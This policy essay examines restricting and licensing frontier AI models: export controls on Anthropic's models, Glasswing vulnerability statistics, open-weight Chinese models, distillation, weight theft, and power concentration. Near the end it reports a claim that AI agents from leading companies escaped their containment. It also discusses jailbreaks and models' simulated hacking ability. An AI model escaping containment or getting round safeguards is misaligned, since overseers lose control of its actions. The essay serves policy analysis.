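On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after it went offline.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that an export licence was no longer necessary. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed:

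- Government partners will get early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before broad release.
- Anthropic will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will set up teams for shared research and give the government a significant amount of computing power for testing.
- It will work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

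Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation. But the first commitment closely resembles the review that the executive order had called voluntary, and Anthropic listed that commitment in the post announcing that the government had lifted the controls. Other developers could still decline the review.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company said that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier interrupts harmless programming work more often, even though, by Anthropic's account, the gap it closed had exposed only routine defensive work.

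After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic continued to coordinate with it over which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5. Officials thus kept some influence over the list without a formal licence. Partners probably kept some of their tools while the controls were in force, since the directive did not cover Anthropic's other models, including Mythos Preview.

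To make such decisions more predictable, Anthropic proposed a common scale for jailbreaks and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. The first is in effect the marginal-risk test, and Amazon's discovery would score low on it, according to Anthropic's experiments. A shared scale would help officials explain a decision, but companies that draft their own standard have reason to set a high threshold for intervention.

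### Did the head start help defenders?

The public evidence mostly concerns open-source software. Anthropic scans this software itself, checks some of the results and reports flaws to each project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. It publishes the totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, draws a harsh conclusion from these totals. The table shows the figures as of 2 November.

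| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Anthropic's models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |
| Flaws that Anthropic's public ledger lists as "fixed" | 217 |

*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains why the last two figures differ. Anthropic counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered its report, while VulnCheck used the narrower category in the ledger. The larger figure better measures how many flaws are gone, but it is still only 12% of those Anthropic reported.

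The backlog of unpatched flaws is growing. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, of which maintainers had patched 97. Over the next 164 days it reported about 21 more a day, while maintainers patched about three. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the flaws already waiting in November, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. This estimate is rough, because repairs come later than reports and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without Anthropic noticing.

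Part of the delay is at Anthropic. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, published on 8 October 2026, reported that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. The company began offering projects free scans that let maintainers sort through the results themselves. It had also sent almost 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

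Checking reports takes maintainers a lot of time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Anthropic says that 94.2% of its checked findings are genuine, but Cornelißen notes that outside firms have checked only about 17% of the total. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. Stenberg's results come from one project, so they can't replace Anthropic's figure.

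VulnCheck also questions whether the flaws were dangerous. It traced 442 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026 up to that point. Attackers had exploited only two of these flaws. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the threat, but attacks would also be rare if defenders had repaired the flaws in time. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though Cornelißen found that its individual figures matched Anthropic's.

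None of these counts directly measures what the selected partners achieved. Anthropic could have scanned open-source projects without giving Mythos to anyone. It reported in June that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly within two months. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco often repair their own software without saying how they found the problem, as Cornelißen points out, so outsiders don't know how many of those flaws remain. Large companies probably did better than volunteers because they have paid security staff and can order their engineers to fix flaws, but no public figures confirm this.

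Limited release delayed wider access to Mythos-level ability. The public got it after nine weeks, in Fable 5, but with strong safeguards. By early December, eight months after Glasswing launched, British government testers had found the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro about equal to Mythos 5 on simulated networks. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

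Open-source maintainers appear to have used little of that time to repair the flaws Anthropic reported. Anthropic wrote as early as June that models could find flaws so quickly that the main obstacle was now checking, reporting and patching them. Its original funding included up to $100 million in free use of the model but only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners can also use Mythos to write patches, but someone still has to check and install them. More money for maintainers would probably have helped open-source software more than a longer restriction.

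### From selected partners to a pause on releases

By autumn Anthropic had made it easier for security specialists to apply for access. In October it combined Glasswing with a separate verification programme and created three levels of access, Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The company now offers its latest version, Mythos 5.2, to vetted security teams and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the April price. Everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the same model with safeguards. Taking applications is fairer than inviting partners, but Anthropic still decides who gets access.

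On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Models already on sale, including Fable 5.2, were not affected.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had separately delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no security incident had caused the delay.

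Anthropic can still use a new model itself while general release is paused. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. After that, staff could be working with a model that the public can't use. Holding back a dangerous model therefore protects people from some misuse but can also widen the developer's lead over everyone else.

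Amodei doesn't think voluntary restraint is enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and govern the pace of frontier development. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators, who can see much more than the public could in April. But the company set the terms of its own pause, and no American law requires it to get outside approval before ending the pause.

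## Can restriction work if comparable models are published elsewhere?

A government can enforce a licence only on companies within its jurisdiction. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it had chosen. By December anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that did about as well as the next version of Mythos on simulated networks. Whether a restriction does more good than harm therefore depends partly on how soon others can build a comparable model and whether they publish it.

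### The feasibility objection

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published by AI as Normal Technology in 2023, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that governments could not enforce a licence to develop AI, because malicious developers can train without one. A government could try to catch them by making data centres report customers who use a great deal of computing power, but this works only while dangerous training runs are large enough to stand out. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller customers in every country that has data centres. The know-how is also hard to contain, since several organisations had already published their full code and training methods.

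Kapoor and Narayanan gave two examples of falling costs. The cost of training an image-recognition program to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 each year. Falcon, one of the best open language models of 2023, took 384 Nvidia chips and 60 days to train, or about 553,000 chip-hours. They priced this at under $1 million, which assumes a rate near the bottom of the cloud prices they list. Those prices put the total between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, and a midsize company could have paid even the higher amount.

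Falcon was well behind GPT-4, though, and Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that models like GPT-4 were expensive to train. Their figures are evidence that a given level of ability soon becomes cheap, but they don't imply that just anyone can reach the frontier.

They also considered a narrower scheme, in which only the most powerful models would need a licence. They thought this might be more feasible but would gain "a few years of time" at most, and would fail unless every capable developer complied or governments took extraordinary powers. The chance that someone publishes a comparable model rises quickly with the number of capable developers outside the scheme. If each has a 20% chance of publishing one in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one does so is 36% with two developers and 89% with ten.

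### How long does cost keep a model out of reach?

The computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance has fallen much faster than it did for image classifiers. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it fell about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) put the figure at about sixfold. According to AI World's *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot says design changes alone made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2, released a year earlier.

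Suppose a model with a dangerous ability costs $1 billion to train today and a group has $10 million to spend. The cost has to fall 100-fold before the group can afford it. If it falls sixfold a year, it would be $167 million after one year, $28 million after two and less than $5 million after three, so the group could afford it after about two years and seven months. If the cost is divided by r each year, the wait in years is log(100) / log(r). The last row of the table assumes that chips also give 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year.

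| Yearly fall in the cost of a given ability | Wait with $100 million | Wait with $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (image recognition, 2012 to 2019) | 4.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 8.4-fold (6-fold, plus cheaper chips) | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The real wait could be longer. The calculation covers only one successful training run, but a newcomer would have to pay for failed experiments too. It also assumes that better methods become public, but the leading companies now keep most of theirs secret.

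Even so, these waits are much longer than the three to seven months by which open models have recently trailed closed ones. Open models arrive sooner because the companies that publish strong ones have far more than $10 million. A small group doesn't have to wait for training to become cheap if Moonshot or Z.ai trains a model and gives it away. If every well-funded developer kept its weights private, the same group might wait two to four years. So how long a restriction lasts depends mostly on what a few rich companies and their governments decide to publish.

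### Independent development, distillation and theft

Rivals can independently develop the abilities of a restricted model. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it found that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at China's frontier. Limiting access to an American model does little to stop them, and announcing the model shows them that its abilities are achievable.

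They can also copy some of it by distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions or tasks, records the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. This saves much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers. It isn't a complete substitute for research, because, as Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* points out, the copier needs a strong model to start with. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), fear of distillation is part of the reason American laboratories don't publish even their older models, and they have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can work together against it.

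Restricting access is more useful against distillation than against independent development, because a copier can hide more easily among millions of paying customers than among 200 vetted organisations. Safeguards may also help. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than the American models. A closed model that refuses to write attacks may leave a copier with few examples to learn from. If so, filters on a public service slow the spread of the most dangerous skills even when they don't stop copying in general.

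Theft gives the thief the restricted model itself, without delay. RAND describes five levels of security for weights. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the middle ones should stop professional criminals and dishonest employees. The top level, meant to stop the most capable states, is expensive and slows a company's own research because engineers can't move files freely. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in 2024 that closed developers were investing vast resources in preventing theft.

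Chinese officials also worry about theft. They have discussed making it a national security offence to steal or leak Chinese AI technology, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). A state that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so the public would be no more exposed to criminals. The restriction would fail only against that state, but that state may be the adversary officials fear most.

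### How close Kimi K3 came

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic first released Claude Fable 5. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day K3 had overtaken Fable 5 on a popular ranking of models for building websites and apps, the first time a Chinese model had done so. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* places it just behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on many benchmarks, and Moonshot wrote that K3 "still trails" the leaders. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early scores and popular demonstrations might overstate the model's reliability in real work.

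The gap was much larger in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model a month earlier. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

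These results understate how useful K3 would be to a criminal. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which the public can't do. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence.

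### Would banning Chinese models help?

K3 came out while Washington was debating limits on open-weight models. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, wrote to the government to oppose blocking the Chinese ones. Tang (2026) reported the letter in a Chinese state newspaper article, *Cutting-off Access to Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, and argued that a block would strengthen the largest American companies. A wider industry letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), defended open weights in general. Anthropic replied that the most dangerous Chinese model might be one trained in secret for the army.

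The US government declined to ban open weights that summer, but the idea remains under discussion. In November, Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what such a ban would look like and whether anyone could carry it out.

A government could enforce parts of a ban on foreign models. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft host Chinese models for their customers, and regulators could order them to stop. They could also forbid American businesses to use the models, or require download sites to remove them. Law-abiding companies would obey, but criminals could keep their copies or download new ones from abroad. A ban would therefore remove many of the models' benefits while doing little to prevent misuse.

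A ban makes more sense if the concern is that the models are unsafe to rely on. The Manhattan Institute cites government tests in which DeepSeek's models were far easier to jailbreak or hijack than American ones. Keeping such models out of government departments and power stations would reduce that risk there, even if everyone else kept using them. Start-ups that depend on open models could also continue to use them.

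Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that penalising open models at home would let other countries take the lead in them. That lead has already largely gone. According to Just Security, China has passed the United States in both monthly and total downloads on Hugging Face. American developers would therefore lose more influence from a restriction at home than they would have in 2023, when Meta's Llama models were the usual choice, and the restriction would remove a smaller share of the world's open models.

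### What export controls can reach

Export controls work best on things that a government can find before they leave the country. Advanced chips are the clearest case, because only a few companies make them. Unpublished weights are harder to track, but officials can require a company to get a permit before sending them abroad. They can also try to control access to a model that stays on American computers, as the Commerce Department did in a June 2026 directive. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at "the right chokepoints".

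In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required companies to get permission before exporting to much of the world the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The framework exempted published weights, as American export rules generally do for freely available information. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best published one. This second exemption was sensible, since guarding a model achieves little if people can download a better one, but it meant that a foreign company could narrow the American rule by publishing a strong model. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply with its main requirements.

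The United States also targets Chinese developers with trade blacklists, sanctions and prosecutions. Lawfare argues that all these measures restrict the inputs to Chinese AI but do nothing to change the incentives for producing it. Chinese cities compete for developers by offering subsidies, and Beijing gives out vouchers for computing power.

The chip controls have helped to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways round them, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites leading Chinese founders who think the shortage of computing power puts China about two years behind. But tests of the finished models show a gap of only months, so the shortage has held back the best models less than the founders' estimate suggests.

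Chip controls can delay Chinese models, but they may also encourage Chinese companies to publish the weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that a company that can't get enough chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. If it publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own machines, and the company still gets attention, investors and recruits.

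### Will Chinese developers keep publishing?

Webster notes that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights at any time, and infers that officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open models put Chinese technology into workplaces around the world and undercut expensive American services. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead officials to stop publication, because people in China have to identify themselves to reach a large audience online and the best models need costly hardware. He thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests is a more plausible reason for officials to change their minds.

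Chinese officials began to discuss restricting the country's AI models in the summer of 2026. In early July the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) links the talks to concern about the models' hacking ability. Ten days after the first reports, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Because he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, Webster reads the speech as a sign that Beijing had not yet decided whether to restrict access.

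On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. It explained them in a set of answers to journalists, 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The main provisions are:

- **Prohibited exports** include technology with which AI generates and alters malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.
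- **Restricted exports**, which need a licence, include AI tools that help to find software flaws. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but selling access to it through an app or online service would not.
- **Open-source releases** of AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry says will in practice be granted on filing.
- **Published technology** would be exempt, whether it came out as open source or in a research paper.

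The draft is therefore much milder than a ban on open weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets it as a signal that Beijing can cut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, also from October, identifies a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was freely downloadable that month, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

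Much depends on how officials apply the ban on malicious-code technology. The ban would clearly cover a specialised hacking tool. A general model that is good at programming can also write attacks, but the ministry's answers leave it unclear whether the ban would cover such a model. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft partly targets the highest-ranked models. Under a strict reading, Beijing could stop the release of a successor to Kimi K3, while under a lenient one nearly everything would get an automatic licence. Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and companies must register certain technology exports until the final rules appear.

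Some developers are closing their models for commercial reasons. Alderson observes that Meta has not published the weights of its Muse Spark models and that Alibaba increasingly releases models first, or only, through its own paid service. DeepSeek, by contrast, has made its licence more permissive. Withers (2024) suggested in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that rising costs and secrecy might make open models fall further behind. That hasn't happened in hacking, where AISI found that the gap had narrowed since 2025. The gap could still widen quickly if Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek changed their policies, because so few companies now publish models near the frontier.

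An agreement between governments is conceivable because so few developers matter. In September the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. Neither is a deal on open weights, but both governments have now tried to control the spread of hacking ability, and together they have authority over nearly all of those developers. They would have authority over a smaller share as training got cheaper and more countries could afford it.

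### What a delay of a few months is worth

Supporters of restriction can accept most of the feasibility objection and reply that they want time. AISI notes that defenders can use the lag to prepare.

The gap between open and closed models recurs with each generation. At METR's estimated rate of progress, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can handle tasks two to four times as long as a newly released open model can. The advantage in cybersecurity could be larger or smaller.

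R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting one provider controls an ability or only decides who can use it easily. Even deciding who has easy access can be worthwhile for defenders, provided they are included. If an open equivalent appears six months after a closed model and the developer spends the first three months testing the model privately, defenders have only three months to prepare. Withholding a model from everyone leaves defenders less time to prepare unless rivals are slowed as well.

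How defenders use a delay in publication matters more than its length. Suppose that publishing a model creates a 2% yearly risk of a disaster, or about 18% over ten years. Delaying publication by six months lowers the ten-year risk only to 17.5%, because the yearly risk after publication is unchanged. If defenders use those six months to halve the yearly risk, the ten-year risk falls to about 9%. In the first months of Project Glasswing, open-source maintainers patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, which was disappointing by that standard.

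A delay of months helps less against biological threats. A software company can release a fix in days, but developing a vaccine, expanding a factory or improving ventilation in public buildings takes much longer. A short delay could still let DNA suppliers tighten their checks on customers. Slower defenses would need a delay of years, which governments could get only if the few companies able to train such models all agreed, or were forced, to keep the weights private.

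Delay also hurts people who would have used an open model for good purposes, because they have to wait for it and pay more in the meantime. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, at advertised prices. When the open model arrives, the lower price benefits attackers as well as schools and small firms that want to test their own defences.

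## How could licensing concentrate power in a few firms?

While a restriction lasts, licensed firms hold the strongest models and everyone else has to rent them or do without. Some advocates of restriction see this as a serious danger. Bengio, who recommended licensing to the US Senate in July 2023, warned two months later in the *Journal of Democracy* that it could harm democracy by letting power concentrate.

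Licensing could keep new competitors out, give the industry influence over its regulator, make many people depend on the same few models or, at worst, help a small group seize control of a country. The evidence is much stronger for some of these dangers than for others.

### What a licence costs a newcomer

Much of the work needed to get a licence is the same for small and large companies. Each has to test its model, protect the weights, pay auditors and answer the regulator's questions. Suppose this work costs $50 million a year. An established developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the licence, while a newcomer with $100 million in revenue would spend half.

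Training costs more than the licence, however. Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. A newcomer that had raised $2 billion to train one could pay for the licence by raising another 2.5%. Supporters of licensing can therefore argue that cost already keeps nearly everyone away from the frontier. Cost was a barrier for earlier models too. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* cites an Epoch estimate that Google DeepMind spent $650 million to train Gemini.

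Waiting for a licence could cost a newcomer more than the licence itself. A company that spends $40 million a month on staff and computing would spend $240 million during a six-month review, before it could sell anything. An established developer would still earn money from its older models during the review.

A high licensing threshold would exempt most small firms. California's SB 53, for example, applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches people to build AI, objects in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that a new company would need permission just as it was about to match the best existing models. By that stage the company could probably afford the fee, but a refusal or a long delay could still ruin it.

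The threshold would also do little to help firms that adapt other companies' models. Few organisations can afford to create a new model, but many can afford to fine-tune one, according to a 2024 essay from Chatham House, a British policy institute. If only licensed organisations could hold the weights of frontier models, these firms would have to buy access from companies that might also compete with them. A law that let developers publish models after passing safety tests would avoid much of this harm.

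So far, the high cost of training has not prevented competition among the companies that can afford it. *Competition in GenAI Updated Assessment*, by the European think tank cep, found the market for general-purpose models notably more competitive than cep had expected, although Nvidia had become even more dominant in chips. According to the OECD, the price of language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. Better chips and algorithms account for some of the fall, but companies without rivals would have had less reason to pass the savings on. New developers can still catch up, as DeepSeek and Moonshot, both founded in 2023, have done.

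### Did licensing keep out new banks and airlines?

Banks in the United States need a charter from a state or federal regulator, and most also need federal deposit insurance. *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that an average of 185 new banks opened each year between 1960 and 2006. Many firms can evidently enter an industry even when they need official permission. From 2010 to 2024, though, an average of fewer than seven new banks opened each year.

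Regulators tightened the rules after the financial crisis of 2007–09. In 2009, for example, the deposit insurer extended the period in which new banks had to follow their approved business plans from three years to seven. Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, used county data to estimate how many banks would have opened without the new rules. They concluded that at least 75% of the decline in new banks would have happened anyway, because of factors such as the weak economy and low interest rates. Existing banks had also become less likely to open branches in new areas, although the seven-year rule didn't apply to them. Adams and Gramlich found it harder to tell how much the rules alone mattered.

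The economy later recovered and interest rates rose above 5%, but few new banks opened. Jones and colleagues attribute this mainly to technology. Online banking lets a large bank serve distant customers without a branch, while a small bank must spread the cost of software over fewer customers. Their model predicts 16 new banks in 2023, or at most 29 with a large cut in both regulation and the money needed to open a bank.

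These figures are rough. The model measures regulation by the number of pages in the Federal Register, which covers rules for the whole economy. It measures technology by investment in computers and software, which has grown over the decades, so some of the effect attributed to technology may come from other long-term changes.

Banking data support the worry that fixed costs weigh more heavily on new firms. Adams and Gramlich found that new banks' running costs, minus income from fees and similar sources, came to 4.1% of their assets, compared with 1.7% for banks with at least $1 billion in assets. Compliance is only part of these costs, and they saw no obvious rise in overheads after the financial crisis. Even a small effect on entry could matter more in AI than in banking. A country with 185 new banks a year can lose ten without much harm, but the frontier of AI has only a handful of serious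 competitors.

Airlines are a clearer case of licensing that blocked competition. From 1938 to 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which American airlines could fly between which cities. According to EBSCO, an established airline that wanted a new route had to convince the board that the route needed more service. New airlines found it almost impossible to enter the national market. Congress ended these controls in 1978 but still required airlines to meet safety standards, and many new airlines started flying. In *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, Borenstein and Rose (2014) found little reason to regret the change, though they discuss concerns about the market power of dominant airlines.

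Whether a licence blocks competition depends largely on the grounds for refusing one. New firms can still enter if every applicant who meets a published safety standard gets a licence, but a regulator that sets the number of firms can turn away a competent applicant. In his testimony, Bengio compares AI licences to pilots' licences, which go to anyone who meets the standard. But he also argues that giving fewer people access reduces the risk, which could lead a regulator to limit the number of licences because each extra holder would count as a danger.

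### Influence over the regulator

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules mainly serve the industry. The economist George Stigler thought this was usual and wrote that "regulation is acquired by the industry". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which quotes him, argues that capture is more likely when technology changes fast, companies know more than officials and a few firms have most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions.

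Companies can capture their regulator without bribing it. The regulator needs people who understand advanced models, and most of those people work for the companies it regulates or hope to. It also needs evidence that only those companies have, such as the material Anthropic redacted from METR's October 2026 assessment.

In their 2023 article for AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the campaign for licensing could be seen as capture. They expected that if it succeeded, companies would dismiss critics as outsiders who didn't understand what the models could do. Licensing could make that accusation partly true, because researchers without access to the strongest models couldn't check the companies' claims about them. The companies would then be the main source of expert advice on whether anyone else should have access.

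Large AI companies have often asked for regulation and licensing, as Chatham House notes, but not consistently. Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency in 2023, but by 2025 he opposed requiring government approval before release. This counts against the idea that leading developers always want licences to keep out competitors. Companies may still be engaged in a broader kind of regulatory capture, pushing for strict rules when those suit them and weak ones otherwise, and rejecting licensing would not prevent that.

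Groups other than AI companies could also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, healthcare, finance, law and the media among the established groups that AI threatens. A regulator under their influence might refuse to license a model because it gave good legal advice cheaply. This would deprive the public of a useful service, but it would also make the AI companies less powerful.

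Howard warns that if AI becomes the most powerful technology in the world, an undemocratic licensing board that decides who may build it could become the most powerful group. He wants governments to employ more people who understand AI, so that they don't have to defer to the industry. A licensing agency would need such people even more than other regulators do, because it would have to judge each application.

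### The full model and the restricted service

Howard's essay critiques *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues. He starts from the claim that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a pen, a computer or an AI model, will never do harm. A government that insists on such a guarantee has to deny people access to the model itself and let them use only a limited service, such as a chatbot.

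The people who hold the full model then have a large advantage. They can use it for anything, fine-tune it and study its internal workings. They can also use it to help build a better model, so their lead may grow with each generation. Howard expects everyone who wants money or power to try to get full access to such a model. Rich companies and governments would train their own, and criminals would steal the weights or bribe somebody to copy them. Ambitious people would seek jobs at the licensed companies or in the agencies that supervise them. The people left with the limited service would mostly be those who obeyed the law.

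Some of this concentration happened in 2026 without a licensing law, when Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos 5 and everyone else the more restricted Fable 5. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that let its product secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski mainly objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

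Such a policy doesn't affect users who have a private copy of a model, and users with several suppliers can switch once they learn of it. Licensing would make this kind of control more harmful if it left users with fewer alternatives.

Howard probably exaggerated how little people can do with a model offered as a service. Customers now build products and run agents on closed models, and some can fine-tune a model on the developer's machines. For most ordinary work, they lose little by not having the weights. The main advantages of holding the weights are earlier access to new models and the ability to remove safeguards and study how the model works.

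He also makes two claims that conflict, that nobody can stop copies from spreading and that restriction would give a few companies enormous power. If the weights leaked quickly, those companies would soon have many rivals, including criminals. If security held, fewer criminals would have the model, but the companies would have more power. A regulator could face either problem but is unlikely to face the worst form of both at once.

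Howard estimated that a company could join the leading AI developers for about $100 million, an amount that every firm on a list of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. Many of those firms could not afford today's prices, so training a rival model is a less realistic way to avoid the concentration he feared. He also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast of a less than 1% chance that transformative general AI would arrive by 2043. Given progress since then, that forecast looks far too low.

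Howard would prefer to regulate how people use AI. Companies would have to disclose when they connected it to sensitive infrastructure, for example, and undergo safety checks before the riskiest connections. This would protect hospitals and power stations without limiting who could hold a model. Howard argues that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But developers run their models during training and testing, and Bengio told the UN in September 2026 that agents from leading companies had escaped their containment. Rules for customers would not have prevented those escapes.

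### When everyone depends on the same models

If thousands of applications use one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it may be able to exploit them all. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan gave GPT-3.5 as an example of such a model. They called this dependence a monoculture, after farms that grow a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease.

They also worried about unfair decisions. Suppose somebody applies to ten employers, each with a 50% chance of rejecting the application. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject it is about 0.1%. If they all use the same AI tool and get the same answer, the chance is 50%. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising this argument in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring system can look like the best choice to each organisation and still leave society worse off than noisier,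 independent judgements would. Later research found that shared systems can also help applicants identify the places likely to accept them.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how much adding members improves a group of AI forecasters. Ten copies of the same model bet on the answers to 50 questions and were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone (70.2%). N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) independent ones. The correlation between copies was about 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasters. The study included Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public, so publishing weights doesn't prevent a monoculture.

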